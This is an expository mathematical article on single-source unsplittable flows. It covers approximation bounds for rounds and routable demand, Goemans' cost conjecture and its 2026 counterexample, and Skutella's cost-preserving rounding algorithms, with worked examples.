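We take $q$ copies of the network and divide every capacity by $q$. We then add a new source with an arc to the source of each copy, and for each terminal $t$ a new vertex $T_t$ with an arc from each copy of $t$. The new arcs have unlimited capacity, and the demand $d(t)$ must travel from the new source to $T_t$. If $x$ is a fractional flow within the original capacities, we can send $x/q$ through each copy and meet every demand.

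The theorem turns this into an unsplittable flow. Each of its paths stays inside one copy, since no arc leads from one copy to another and no arc leaves any $T_t$, so the demands in each copy form a round. In that round, the load on arc $a$ is less than $u(a)/q$ plus the largest demand. The round is feasible if this bound is at most $u(a)$ for every arc $a$, because each round can use the whole capacity of the original arc.

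Suppose the smallest capacity and the largest demand are both 10. Two copies are enough for the demands of at most 5, because each arc carries less than $u(a)/2 + 5$, which is at most $u(a)$ since $u(a) \ge 10$.

For the demands above 5, we use three copies. In each copy, an arc carries less than $u(a)/3 + 10$, which is at most $u(a)$ if $u(a) \ge 15$. If $u(a) < 15$, we need the sharper form of the theorem, by which all but one of the demands on an arc sum to less than its fractional load. That load is below 5 in each copy, and each of these demands is above 5, so at most one can use the arc. It fits because $u(a) \ge 10$. The small demands take two rounds and the large ones take three, for a total of five.

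More generally, $q$ rounds are enough if every demand is at most $(1 - 1/q)\,u_{\min}$, or if every demand is between $d/(q-1)$ and $d$ for some $d \le u_{\min}$. Taking $q = 2$ in the second condition shows that two rounds are enough if all demands are equal. Beauquier, Hell and Perennes had already used a similar construction for networks in which all demands and capacities are equal.

If the cut condition fails, we take $\lceil 2\alpha \rceil$ copies for the small demands and $\lceil 3\alpha \rceil$ for the large ones, where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives at most $5\lceil\alpha\rceil$ rounds. Any solution needs at least $\lceil\alpha\rceil$ rounds, because running $r$ rounds at once would produce a congestion of at most $r$. The method is therefore a 5-approximation, which improves on Kolliopoulos and Stein's factor of 13. Kleinberg had proved that some constant factor was possible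 but had not calculated it.

Five rounds may be more than necessary, but two are not always enough. Dinitz and colleagues constructed a family of networks with $2n$ demands of $1 - 4/n$ and three demands of 1. A fractional flow can serve all of them together, but an unsplittable flow can serve at most $n + 1$ terminals per round. For $n = 100$, there are 200 demands of 0.96 and three of 1. Two rounds serve at most 202 of the 203 terminals, so a third is needed, although two would be enough if all the demands were exactly equal.

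If capacities are whole numbers and no demand exceeds 1, four rounds are enough, because the demands of at least 1/2 now need only two. An arc of capacity 1 has capacity 1/2 in each of two copies, so at most one of these demands uses it in each copy. An arc of capacity $k \ge 2$ carries less than $k/2 + 1$ in each copy, which is at most $k$. If, in addition, every demand is 1, 1/2, 1/4 or a further halving, three rounds are enough. By the classical result on equal demands, the demands of 1 fit in a single round, and the rest take two.

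It is NP-hard to guarantee fewer than twice the minimum number of rounds, since this would require distinguishing instances that need one round from those that need two. Skutella points out that this implies little about instances that need many rounds. There might still be a fast algorithm that never uses more than one round above the minimum.

### How much fits into one round

At least one of the five rounds must deliver at least a fifth of the total demand. Dinitz and colleagues raised this guarantee to 22.6% by combining two methods, one for small demands and one for large ones. We can choose units so that $u_{\min} = 1$. Both methods take a size limit $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and ignore all demands larger than $\beta$.

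The small-demand method delivers a share $1 - \beta$ of the remaining demand, which is 3/5 when $\beta = 0.4$. We make five copies of the network with full capacities, send 3/5 of the fractional flow through each, and require each delivery three times. After the conversion, each arc carries less than $0.6\,u(a) + 0.4$, which is at most $u(a)$. The arc from a copy of $t$ to $T_t$ has a fractional load of only $0.6\,d(t)$, so the sharper form of the theorem allows at most one delivery on it. The three deliveries to $t$ must therefore use different copies. Together the five copies deliver the remaining demand three times, so at least one copy delivers at least 3/5 of it.

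The large-demand method rounds every demand up to $\beta$ and every capacity down to a multiple of $\beta$. All demands are then equal, so the classical result lets us find the most valuable set of terminals that single paths can serve, counting each terminal at its original demand. Rounding down removes less than half of any capacity, so more than half of the original fractional flow still fits. This gives a terminal with demand $d$ more than $d/2$ of the $\beta$ units it now asks for. The best set of terminals is worth at least as much as this partial service, so the method delivers more than

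$$\sum_{t \,:\, d(t) \le \beta} \frac{d(t)}{2\beta}\, d(t).$$

If all demands have the same size, setting $\beta$ to that size delivers more than half of the total. The general guarantee is lower because demands can differ in size.

The algorithm tries both methods at many size limits and keeps the best result. Let $z$ be the share of the total demand that it delivers. Each method at each limit gives a lower bound on $z$, and the proof adds up these bounds with weights chosen so that every unit of demand counts exactly once. For very closely spaced limits, we can write the sum as an integral. Fix a number $r$ between 0 and 1. The small-demand method gets weight $1/(r(1-\beta))$ for $\beta < r$. The large-demand method gets weight $2/\beta$ for $\beta > r$, and an extra weight of 2 at $\beta = 1$. A unit belonging to a demand of size $d > r$ then counts

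$$\int_d^1 \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{d}{2\beta}\,d\beta \;+\; 2\cdot\frac{d}{2} \;=\; (1-d) + d \;=\; 1.$$

If $d \le r$, the small-demand method contributes $1 - d/r$ and the large-demand method $d/r$, which again makes 1. So $z$ times the total weight is at least 1:

$$\frac{1}{z} \;\le\; 2 + 2\ln\frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $r \approx 0.738$, where it is just under 4.4226, so $z$ exceeds 0.226. Ten equally spaced limits already guarantee 0.214. Dinitz and colleagues report that no other way of combining these two methods gives a better constant.

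If the cut condition fails, a maximum fractional flow may deliver only part of each demand. Dinitz and colleagues extended the theorem to this case by showing that some unsplittable flow delivers at least as much in total as the fractional flow, within the theorem's limit on overload. It serves some terminals in full and others not at all. This leads to a 4.43-approximation for the maximum routable demand. Kolliopoulos and Stein had guaranteed 0.075 of the maximum, or a factor of about 13.

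Dinitz and colleagues also build networks in which a fractional flow meets every demand but no unsplittable flow delivers more than about 38.45% of the total. Each network has $q$ similar parts, which can each serve one terminal per round, and a separate route that can serve one more. With 1,000 parts, the network has 1,000 pairs of demands just above 0.5 and about 347 further pairs whose sizes fall gradually from 1 to 0.5, for a total demand of about 1,500. A round can serve only one terminal from each of the 347 pairs, except for one pair that can use the separate route. The best round serves one terminal from each of these pairs, delivering about 250 units, and uses the other 653 parts for demands just above 0.5, adding about 327. As $q$ grows, the share delivered approaches $(3 - \ln 2)/6$.

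When capacities are whole numbers and demands are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, the guarantee rises to 38.36%. The worst instance that Dinitz and colleagues knew of allows 75%. For directed networks in general, Skutella proved that guaranteeing more than half of the maximum routable demand is NP-hard. The proof again uses some arcs with capacities slightly below the largest demand.

### The bounds since 1999

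The table assumes that every arc can carry any single demand. The last column compares unsplittable flows with a fractional flow that meets all demands.

| Problem | Kleinberg, 1996 | Kolliopoulos and Stein, 1997 | Dinitz and colleagues, 1999 | Worst known instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 16 | 3.23 | 2 | arbitrarily close to 2 |
| Rounds | unspecified constant | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| Share of demand routable in one round | unspecified constant | 0.075 | 0.226 | 0.3845 |

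The 1999 guarantees still appear to be the best known. In February 2026, Debgupta and colleagues gave the same figures for rounds and routable demand, and the same gaps between guarantee and worst instance. For congestion, the algorithm achieves a factor of 2 and the hardness limit is 3/2. The same gap appears in scheduling, where Skutella called closing it a long-standing open problem. *Learning-Augmented Approximation for Unrelated-Machines Makespan Scheduling* (2026) gives the same two factors for a more general scheduling problem, in which a job may take longer on one machine than on another.

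None of these results limits the cost of the flow. Splitting the fractional flow evenly across $q$ copies of the network leaves its total cost unchanged, but converting it to single paths can greatly increase the cost. Skutella gives an example with six terminals in which all capacities are 1 and only two arcs have a cost, of 1 per unit. The only fractional flow within the capacities sends a small amount $\varepsilon$ along each of these arcs, so it costs $2\varepsilon$. Whichever cycle the 1999 algorithm chooses first, it adds flow to one of the two costly arcs and then sends a whole demand across it, which brings the cost to at least 1. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the unsplittable flow costs at least fifty times as much as the fractional one, and the ratio grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Skutella later proved weaker versions of all three guarantees that also keep the cost within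 a budget.

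## What did Goemans conjecture, and what would it have meant?

The example from Skutella shows that the 1999 algorithm can pick an expensive routing. But a network usually has many admissible routings, and the algorithm finds only one of them. Goemans conjectured that at least one is always cheap enough: for every fractional flow $x$ and all arc costs $c(a) \ge 0$, there is an unsplittable flow $y$ with

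$$y(a) \le x(a) + d_{\max} \ \text{ for every arc } a \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_a c(a)\,y(a) \;\le\; \sum_a c(a)\,x(a).$$

Goemans conjectured that some unsplittable flow is both admissible and cost-preserving. If every cost is zero, the cost condition always holds, and the conjecture reduces to the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans theorem. Cho and Wein therefore call the theorem the unweighted version of the conjecture.

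The conjecture allows the routing to depend on the costs, and sometimes it must. The two-arc network from the proof of the theorem, with a fractional load of 2.5 on each arc and demands of 3 and 2, is an example. If only the upper arc has a cost, a cost-preserving routing puts at most 2.5 on it, and if only the lower arc has a cost, the same limit applies there. No single routing meets both limits, because the loads total 5 and neither can be exactly 2.5. So even if the conjecture were true, it would not guarantee a routing that limits two kinds of cost at once, such as money and fuel.

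Published statements of the conjecture differ in two details. Both Traub and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues also require that an algorithm find $y$ in polynomial time, while Ge and colleagues require only that $y$ exist. The theorem keeps the overload strictly below $d_{\max}$, while the usual form of the conjecture allows exactly $d_{\max}$. The seven-vertex counterexample disproves all versions, because no suitable $y$ exists for it even under the weakest one.

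### Whose conjecture, and how old?

Dinitz, Garg and Goemans proved the theorem together, but specialists have long credited the conjecture about costs to Goemans alone. It does not appear in the three authors' 1999 paper. The name "Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture" spread with the news of 2026, and Rybin used it when asking ChatGPT for a counterexample, in a first prompt that Ge and colleagues reproduce. The 1999 theorem still stands, but the longer name makes it easy to think that it has been disproved, so "Goemans' conjecture" is the clearer name.

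The conjecture is usually dated to January 2000. In the closing remarks of the 2002 paper, Skutella cites a personal communication from Goemans that month for the conjecture, and thanks Goemans for motivating the research by pointing it out. Skutella presented an extended abstract at a conference in 2000, and the journal received the manuscript that August and put the article online in October 2001. According to Ge and colleagues, Salazar and Skutella give the same month for the conjecture in *Single-source k-splittable min-cost flows* (2009).

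The conjecture was therefore about 26 and a half years old when Rybin announced the counterexample in July 2026. This is consistent with the September 2025 version of *Integer and Unsplittable Multiflows in Series-Parallel Digraphs* (Majthoub Almoghrabi, Skutella and Warode, 2024), which calls it 25 years old. The figure of "about 30 years" is a generous rounding for the conjecture, but would be accurate for the underlying problem, which Kleinberg posed in 1996.

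### Why the 1999 algorithm does not prove it

Suppose that, of the two parallel arcs, the upper one is free and the lower one costs 1 per unit. The fractional flow then costs 2.5. There are four routings:

| Demands on the free arc | Demands on the costly arc | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | none | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| none | 3 and 2 | 5 |

All four are admissible, since no arc gains more than 2.5 and the largest demand is 3. But only the first two are cost-preserving.

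The 1999 algorithm can end at any of them. Moving a terminal only assigns some of the existing flow to a particular demand, so it does not change the total cost. Shifting flow between arcs does. Once the demand of 2 has moved back along the free arc, shifting 0.5 to the costly arc raises the cost from 2.5 to 3, while shifting 2.5 off the costly arc lowers it to 0.

An obvious fix is to always shift flow around a cycle in a direction that doesn't raise the cost. Such a direction always exists, because if shifting flow one way raises the cost, shifting it the other way lowers the cost by the same amount per unit. Skutella uses this rule in an algorithm for the case where, for any two demands, the larger is a multiple of the smaller.

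The 1999 algorithm, however, can rarely choose the direction of a shift. Its limit on overload depends on adding flow only to singular arcs, and reversing a shift would add flow to the cycle's forward arcs, which often are not singular. Both directions are safe if every arc on the cycle is singular, as in the two-arc network.

The four-vertex network from the theorem's proof shows the conflict. Suppose the direct arc $(s,v)$ costs 1 per unit of flow and the other arcs cost nothing. The fractional flow then costs 3. In the run described earlier, each of the two shifts adds 2 units to this arc, so the cost rises to 5 and then to 7. Reversing the first shift would have lowered the cost, but it would have added flow to $(s,u)$, which was not singular at that point.

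This doesn't contradict the conjecture, because another admissible routing sends both demands through $u$ at zero cost. The algorithm could have found that routing by choosing different cycles. But no rule for choosing cycles works in general, because in Skutella's example with six terminals, every cycle available at the first step leads to a high cost.

### The conjecture without costs

There is an equivalent form of the conjecture that does not mention costs. Let $x$ be a fractional flow on an acyclic network. Then Goemans' conjecture holds for $x$ under all nonnegative costs exactly when $x$ is a convex combination of admissible unsplittable flows $y_1, \dots, y_r$. This means that there are weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$ with

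$$x(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \lambda_i\, y_i(a) \ \text{ for every arc } a, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{r} \lambda_i = 1.$$

In *Convex combinations of single source unsplittable flows*, Martens, Salazar and Skutella (2007) state this form of the conjecture and prove a weaker version in which the flows serve slightly altered demands. Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues use the same form as their main statement of the conjecture and put the version with costs in a footnote.

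In the two-arc network, the loads (2.5, 2.5) are the average of (3, 2) and (2, 3). In the freight example, the split plan's loads are the average of those in the two plans that send the shipments through different hubs. One plan sends the 6 tonnes through $h_1$ and the 4 tonnes through $h_2$, and the other does the reverse. On average, each hub road carries 5 tonnes, and each road beyond the hubs carries 3 tonnes if it leads to the first customer and 2 if it leads to the second. The two plans cost 14 and 16, and their average is 15, the cost of the split plan.

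We can also read the weights as probabilities. If the depot draws plan $y_i$ with probability $\lambda_i$ each morning, no order is ever split, and the expected load on every road equals its load in the fractional flow. No road ever carries more than $d_{\max}$ above that load.

The last condition is the difficult one. Without it, a decomposition always exists on an acyclic network, because we can split $x$ into paths for each terminal and choose one path per terminal at random, with probability proportional to the flow on it. The expected loads match $x$, but single outcomes can be very uneven. Suppose ten demands of 1 are each split equally between two arcs, so that each arc carries 5. If we choose the arc for each demand by a separate coin toss, about a third of the outcomes put seven or more demands on the same arc, which exceeds the limit of 5 + 1. We can avoid this by coordinating the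 choices so that five demands always go each way.

Goemans' conjecture is true when all demands equal 1, by a classical theorem. As Morell and Skutella recall, if the demands are whole numbers, any fractional flow $x$ is a convex combination of flows whose load on each arc $a$ is $x(a)$ rounded up or down to a whole number. When every demand is 1 and the network is acyclic, these flows are unsplittable, and rounding up adds less than 1 to each load. The conjecture would have extended this theorem to demands of any size.

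### Why the two forms are equivalent

One direction takes only a line. If $x$ is a convex combination of $y_1, \dots, y_r$, then

$$\sum_a c(a)\,x(a) \;=\; \sum_i \lambda_i \sum_a c(a)\,y_i(a),$$

so the cost of $x$ is a weighted average of the costs of the $y_i$. They can't all cost more than their average, so at least one of them is cost-preserving. Which one it is depends on $c$, but the decomposition itself does not.

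For the other direction, suppose that $x$ is not a convex combination of admissible unsplittable flows. We need nonnegative costs under which every admissible unsplittable flow costs more than $x$.

We treat each flow as a point in space, with one coordinate per arc, and write $w \cdot z$ for $\sum_a w(a)z(a)$. There are finitely many admissible unsplittable flows, and by the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans theorem there is at least one. Their convex combinations form a polytope $P$, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, and $x$ lies outside it. Let $p$ be the point of $P$ closest to $x$, and let $w = p - x$. For any admissible unsplittable flow $y$, the line segment from $p$ to $y$ lies in $P$. Moving along it from $p$ can't bring us closer to $x$, so $w \cdot (y - p) \ge 0$. Therefore

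$$w \cdot y \;\ge\; w \cdot p \;=\; w \cdot x + w \cdot w \;>\; w \cdot x.$$

A flat surface perpendicular to $w$, called a separating hyperplane, has $x$ on one side and all of $P$ on the other. If each arc $a$ has cost $w(a)$, every admissible unsplittable flow costs more than $x$.

Some of these numbers may be negative, however, and the conjecture only concerns nonnegative costs. To repair this, we give each vertex $v$ a number $\pi(v)$, called its potential, and replace the cost of each arc $a = (u,v)$ by

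$$c(a) = w(a) + \pi(v) - \pi(u).$$

Along a path from $s$ to $t$, the potentials of the intermediate vertices cancel, so the cost of the path changes by $\pi(t) - \pi(s)$ whichever route it takes. The total cost of any flow that serves the demands, fractional or unsplittable, therefore changes by the same amount:

$$c \cdot z \;=\; w \cdot z + \sum_t d(t)\,\bigl(\pi(t) - \pi(s)\bigr).$$

A flow that was cheaper than another before the change is still cheaper afterwards, and by the same margin.

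We now choose potentials that make every cost nonnegative. Because the network is acyclic, we can number its vertices so that every arc leads from a lower number to a higher one. Let $M$ be the largest absolute value of any $w(a)$, and give vertex number $i$ the potential $iM$. This adds at least $M$ to the cost of each arc, so every cost becomes nonnegative. Every admissible unsplittable flow still has a higher cost than $x$, so Goemans' conjecture fails for $x$.

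In the two-arc network, for example, $w$ might be 0 on the upper arc and −1 on the lower. Raising the potential of the terminals' vertex by 1 changes these costs to 1 and 0. Every flow now costs 5 more, because the total demand is 5. The fractional flow goes from −2.5 to 2.5, and the routing with 3 units on the lower arc goes from −3 to 2. Allowing negative costs would therefore not make the conjecture stronger on acyclic networks.

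Potentials don't help when the network has directed cycles, because the changes they make to the arc costs cancel around a cycle. If the numbers $w(a)$ on a cycle have a negative sum, at least one of its arcs will have a negative cost whatever potentials we choose. The equivalence also fails. In the earlier example of 100 tonnes circulating between two towns, no unsplittable flow puts more than 10 tonnes on either arc, so no average of such flows can reach 100. The conjecture may well still hold for this flow, because it lets the load on an arc fall by any amount. For networks with cycles, the right condition is that some convex combination of admissible unsplittable flows has a load of *at most* $x(a)$ on every arc.

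The equivalent form also simplifies the search for a counterexample. If a fractional flow $x$ lies outside the polytope $P$, a separating hyperplane gives suitable costs, so one doesn't have to guess them. If a network is small enough to list all its admissible unsplittable flows, a linear program can decide whether $x$ lies in $P$. Rybin's network has only eight unsplittable flows in total.

### What a proof would have given

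Suppose a planner wants the cheapest plan in which no delivery is split, but can compute only the cheapest fractional plan within the capacities. If Goemans' conjecture were true, some single-path plan would cost no more than this fractional plan and exceed each capacity by at most $d_{\max}$.

That plan would also cost no more than the cheapest single-path plan within the capacities, if there is one, since every such plan is also a fractional plan. Keeping deliveries whole would therefore never cost extra money, though it might require a limited amount of extra capacity. In the freight example, the planner could pay 14 instead of 15 and put 1 tonne too many on the road to $h_1$.

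The size of the overload would matter most on busy arcs. For arbitrary demands, Skutella proved that some unsplittable flow costs no more than $x$ and has a load below $2x(a) + d_{\max}$ on every arc. A refined version lowers the limit to

$$\sqrt2\,x(a) + \Bigl(1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\Bigr)d_{\max}.$$

If a road carries 1,000 tonnes in the fractional plan and the largest order is 6 tonnes, the first bound allows almost 2,006 tonnes and the second about 1,424. Goemans' conjecture would have lowered the limit to 1,006 tonnes.

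A proof of the conjecture with an efficient algorithm would also have improved the results on Kleinberg's optimization problems with a fixed budget. If every arc can carry any single demand, Skutella's algorithm finds a routing that stays within the budget and has at most three times the lowest congestion possible for that budget. The conjecture would have reduced this factor to 2, by the same calculation as in the problem without costs.

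Goemans' conjecture would also have reduced the number of rounds. When a fractional flow within the capacities serves every terminal, Skutella needs eight rounds to serve them all on single paths at no extra total cost: four for demands of at most half the smallest capacity, and four for larger ones. With the conjecture, two rounds would have been enough for the small demands, for a total of six. Reaching the five rounds that are possible without a budget would have required a stronger conjecture that also preserved the sharper form of the theorem.

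## For which demands was the conjecture proved?

Goemans' conjecture is true when all demands are equal, and also when the larger of any two demands is a multiple of the smaller, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8. Both results hold on every network, and the 2026 counterexample does not affect them. Ge and colleagues give its demands as 15, 10 and 15, which fit neither case because 15 is not a multiple of 10.

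### Equal demands

Suppose every terminal has the same demand $d$. We divide the loads and demands by $d$, so that every demand is 1. We then require the scaled load on each arc $a$ to stay between $x(a)/d$ rounded down and $x(a)/d$ rounded up. The scaled fractional flow meets these limits, so the cheapest flow within them costs no more. Since the limits and demands are whole numbers, some cheapest flow has whole-number loads. It splits into one path per terminal, each carrying 1 unit. Multiplying by $d$ gives an unsplittable flow that costs no more than $x$ and satisfies $y(a) < x(a) + d$, because rounding up adds less than 1 to each scaled load.

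The argument depends on the claim about whole-number loads, and Skutella describes a simple procedure that produces them. No vertex can touch exactly one arc whose scaled load is not whole, since all its other loads and its demand would be whole and the flow has to balance. So if we follow the arcs with non-whole loads, ignoring their directions, we eventually close a cycle. We shift flow around the cycle in a direction that does not raise the cost, and stop as soon as some load becomes whole. Each shift permanently fixes the load of at least one arc, so $m$ shifts are enough. No load ever passes a whole number, so every load ends at its original value rounded up or down.

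Unlike in the 1999 algorithm, both directions are safe here, because any load may move to the next whole number above or below.

For example, suppose the depot from the first section has three customers who each order 4 tonnes, and the fractional plan sends half of each order through each hub. Each hub road carries 6 tonnes. If the roads to $h_1$ and $h_2$ cost 1 and 2 per tonne, the plan costs 18. After dividing by 4, the hub roads carry 1.5 units each and the six roads beyond them carry 0.5 each. The first shift moves half a unit for customer $t_1$ from $h_2$ to $h_1$, so the hub roads carry 2 and 1 units. The second shift runs through both hubs and the other two customers and sends $t_2$'s order entirely through $h_1$ and $t_3$'s entirely through $h_2$. The hub roads now carry 8 and 4 tonnes. The overload is 2 tonnes, half the limit, and the cost has fallen to 16.

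### Demands that divide one another

With demands of several sizes, whole-number loads are not enough, because a flow with whole-number loads can still split a demand of 2 into two halves. Skutella's algorithm deals with one size at a time, starting with the smallest. Let the different sizes be $\delta_1 < \delta_2 < \dots < \delta_r$, where each divides the next and $\delta_r = d_{\max}$. For each size $\delta_j$ in turn, the algorithm takes three steps:

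1. Give each arc a capacity equal to its current load, rounded up to a multiple of $\delta_j$.
2. Find a cheapest flow within these capacities whose loads are all multiples of $\delta_j$.
3. For each terminal with demand $\delta_j$, choose a path on which every arc still carries flow. Send the demand along it, and subtract that demand from the flow.

Every remaining demand is a multiple of $\delta_j$, so the second step is the equal-demand argument with $\delta_j$ as the unit. In the third step, every arc with flow carries at least $\delta_j$, which is enough for the whole demand.

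The cost never rises. The flow from the previous round fits within the rounded-up capacities, so the minimum-cost flow found in the second step costs no more. The third step only reserves part of the existing flow for a terminal, so it adds no cost.

Take two parallel arcs to a vertex with three terminals, whose demands are 1, 2 and 4. The upper arc is free and carries 0.3, while the lower arc costs 1 per unit and carries 6.7. One possible run of the algorithm is as follows, with the upper load first in each pair:

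| Size | Loads before rounding | Loads after rounding | Route of this demand | Loads left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 and 6.7 | 1 and 6 | lower arc | 1 and 5 |
| 2 | 1 and 5 | 2 and 4 | lower arc | 2 and 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 4 and 0 | upper arc | 0 and 0 |

The unsplittable flow puts 4 units on the upper arc and 3 on the lower, so the cost falls from 6.7 to 3. The overload on the upper arc is 3.7, just below the largest demand.

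### Why the rounding errors stay below the largest demand

The upper arc gained flow in all three rounds, by 0.7, 1 and 2. The first round starts from arbitrary loads, so rounding to a multiple of 1 adds less than 1. In the second round, every load is a multiple of 1, so rounding it up to a multiple of 2 adds at most 1. In the third, every load is a multiple of 2, so rounding it up to a multiple of 4 adds at most 2. The total increase is therefore less than 4, whereas using only the bounds of 1, 2 and 4 for the separate rounds would allow it to approach 7.

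In general, a multiple of $\delta_{j-1}$ that is not a multiple of $\delta_j$ lies at most $\delta_j - \delta_{j-1}$ below the next multiple of $\delta_j$. The first round adds less than $\delta_1$, so

$$y(a) - x(a) \;<\; \delta_1 + (\delta_2 - \delta_1) + \dots + (\delta_r - \delta_{r-1}) \;=\; \delta_r \;=\; d_{\max}.$$

If the largest demand that uses an arc $a$ has size $\delta_j$, the sum for that arc can stop at $\delta_j$, because later rounds route nothing across it. Therefore, all but one of the demands on $a$ sum to less than $x(a)$. This is the sharper form of the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans theorem, with a cost guarantee added. If all loads in $x$ are multiples of the smallest demand $d_{\min}$, the first round adds nothing and the overload is at most $d_{\max} - d_{\min}$.

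The argument fails for demands of 15, 10 and 15. Loads cannot all be multiples of 10, because two terminals need 15. They can all be multiples of 5, but then the demand of 10 may arrive as 5 units along each of two different paths, with no single path carrying 10 units throughout.

Kolliopoulos and Stein had obtained a variant of the theorem for demands that differ by powers of 2, and Debgupta and colleagues credit them alongside Skutella. Powers of 2 also make the algorithm faster. After the first round, any load that still needs rounding is halfway between two multiples of the new unit, so a single shift rounds the load on every arc of a cycle.

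By the equivalence explained in the previous section, a fractional flow with such demands on an acyclic network is also a convex combination of admissible unsplittable flows. Morell and Skutella proved this directly, with an additional limit on how much load an arc may lose. Their proof keeps several rounded flows in each round, weighted so that their average is the flow before rounding, where Skutella's algorithm keeps only the cheapest. In the example, the upper load of 0.3 becomes 1 with weight 0.3 and 0 with weight 0.7. A load of 1 then becomes 2 or 0 with equal weight, and a load of 2 becomes 4 or 0. The result is

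$$(0.3,\ 6.7) \;=\; 0.075 \cdot (4,\ 3) \;+\; 0.925 \cdot (0,\ 7).$$

### Rounding arbitrary demands to powers of 2

Skutella extended the algorithm to arbitrary demands by rounding each one down to the smallest demand times a power of 2. If the smallest demand is 1, for instance, 3 becomes 2 and 7 becomes 4. The algorithm then finds paths for the rounded demands and sends the original demands along them.

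This last step could raise the cost, so the algorithm first saves enough to offset the increase. When it rounds down a demand, that demand's terminal needs less flow, so the algorithm removes the surplus from the most expensive paths that still carry flow to the terminal. Suppose demands of 1 and 7 share two parallel arcs that carry 4 units each. The first arc costs 1 per unit and the second costs 3, for a total of 16. Rounding 7 down to 4 frees 3 units, and removing them from the second arc saves 9. This leaves 4 units on the first arc and 1 on the second, at a cost of 7. The algorithm can now send the rounded demand of 4 along the first arc and the demand of 1 along the second. Restoring the missing 3 units on the first arc adds 3 to the cost, for a total of 10.

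Restoring a terminal's demand never costs more than removing its surplus saved. The path chosen for the terminal still carried flow after the removals, so it costs no more per unit than any path from which the algorithm removed the surplus.

The price is a larger overload. Each original demand is less than twice its rounded value. By the sharper form of the theorem, all but the largest of the rounded demands on an arc sum to less than $x(a)$, so the corresponding original demands sum to less than $2x(a)$. Adding the largest gives the bound quoted earlier:

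$$y(a) \;<\; 2x(a) + d_{\max}.$$

Finer rounding reduces the factor of 2. If we also allow sizes that are $\sqrt2$ times a power of 2, each demand shrinks by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$. We can separate the sizes into two groups, the powers of 2 and $\sqrt2$ times the powers of 2, so that within each group every size divides all larger ones. The algorithm converts each group separately, adding an overload of $d_{\max}$ for one and $d_{\max}/\sqrt2$ for the other. This gives the second bound from the previous section, $\sqrt2\,x(a) + (1 + 1/\sqrt2)\,d_{\max}$, which is lower than the first on arcs where $x(a)$ exceeds about $1.2\,d_{\max}$. Still finer rounding would bring the factor closer to 1, but it would need more groups and so add more overload.

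Both bounds let the overload grow with the load, so neither limits it to a fixed multiple of $d_{\max}$. In 2025 Swamy and colleagues still described it as wide open whether some fixed multiple is enough for arbitrary demands if the cost must not rise.

### Congestion within a budget

Suppose a planner has a budget $B$ and wants the lowest possible congestion. Let $\alpha \ge 1$ be the smallest factor for which a fractional flow within the capacities $\alpha u(a)$ costs at most $B$. If every arc can carry any single demand, Skutella's bound gives

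$$y(a) \;<\; 2\alpha u(a) + d_{\max} \;\le\; 3\alpha u(a),$$

and the unsplittable flow stays within the budget. Earlier algorithms that took costs into account could exceed both limits. Kolliopoulos and Stein also guaranteed three times the lowest congestion, but at up to twice the budget, because they rounded demands up instead of down. They could bring the cost as close to the budget as they liked, but only by letting the congestion guarantee grow.

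The table gives each guarantee as a multiple of the lowest congestion and of the budget, assuming that every arc can carry any single demand.

| Result | Congestion | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg, undirected networks | 10.47 | 7.47 |
| Kolliopoulos and Stein | 3 | 2 |
| Dinitz and colleagues | 2 | no guarantee |
| Skutella, arbitrary demands | 3 | 1 |
| Skutella, demands that divide one another | 2 | 1 |

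When some arcs are too small for some demands, Skutella's algorithm guarantees a congestion factor of $3 + 2\sqrt2 \approx 5.83$ while staying within the budget. Kolliopoulos and Stein had reached the same factor for the problem without costs. Like the 5-approximation described earlier, the algorithm converts each size class separately, but here the sizes in each class are up to about 1.71 times those in the next.

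If the demands divide one another, this factor falls to 3, and it falls further when the sizes are far apart. For sizes 1, 10, 100 and so on, we convert all demands of one size together. On an arc of scaled capacity $u$, the fractional load is at most $u$. Successive sizes add overloads of less than $u$, $u/10$, $u/100$ and so on, so the total load is less than about $2.11u$.

Copying the network also works within a budget and gives the eight rounds mentioned in the previous section. Four copies are enough for demands of at most $u_{\min}/2$, because each arc $a$ in a copy carries less than $2 \cdot u(a)/4 + u_{\min}/2 \le u(a)$.

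Four more copies serve the demands between $u_{\min}/2$ and $u_{\min}$, all of which the algorithm rounds down to half the largest demand. If $u(a) \ge 2d_{\max}$, the same calculation works. If $u(a) < 2d_{\max}$, all but one of the rounded demands on the arc sum to less than $u(a)/4 < d_{\max}/2$, the size of one rounded demand, so at most one demand can use the arc, and it fits. A single round can therefore deliver at least an eighth of the total demand within the budget, compared with 22.6% when cost does not matter.

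### How much better could an algorithm do?

Skutella's hardness results for congestion and the maximum routable demand hold even without costs. On directed networks, both hold even with only two terminals.

The proof for two terminals uses demands of 1 and $\delta \approx 0.618$ and encodes a logical formula in the network. The formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several variables to have a particular truth value. The demand of 1 passes a fork for every variable, and the branch it takes sets that variable to true or false. The demand of $\delta$ must pass through every clause in turn, each time crossing an arc on a branch that the demand of 1 does not use. It can get through a clause this way exactly when the truth values satisfy the clause. If no assignment of truth values satisfies the whole formula, the congestion is at least 1.618, for the same reason as in the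 earlier proof with several smaller demands.

For the maximum routable demand, $\delta$ is just below 1. Either both demands fit, or the best routing delivers only the larger one, which is just over half the total.

A strict budget makes the problem harder even when every arc can carry any single demand. Kolliopoulos (2005), in *Minimum-cost single-source 2-splittable flow*, cites a proof by Erlebach and Hall that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a congestion factor below 2 in this case without exceeding the budget. An efficient algorithm for Goemans' conjecture would have matched this bound by guaranteeing a factor of 2. Skutella's algorithm already guarantees that factor within the budget when the demands divide one another.

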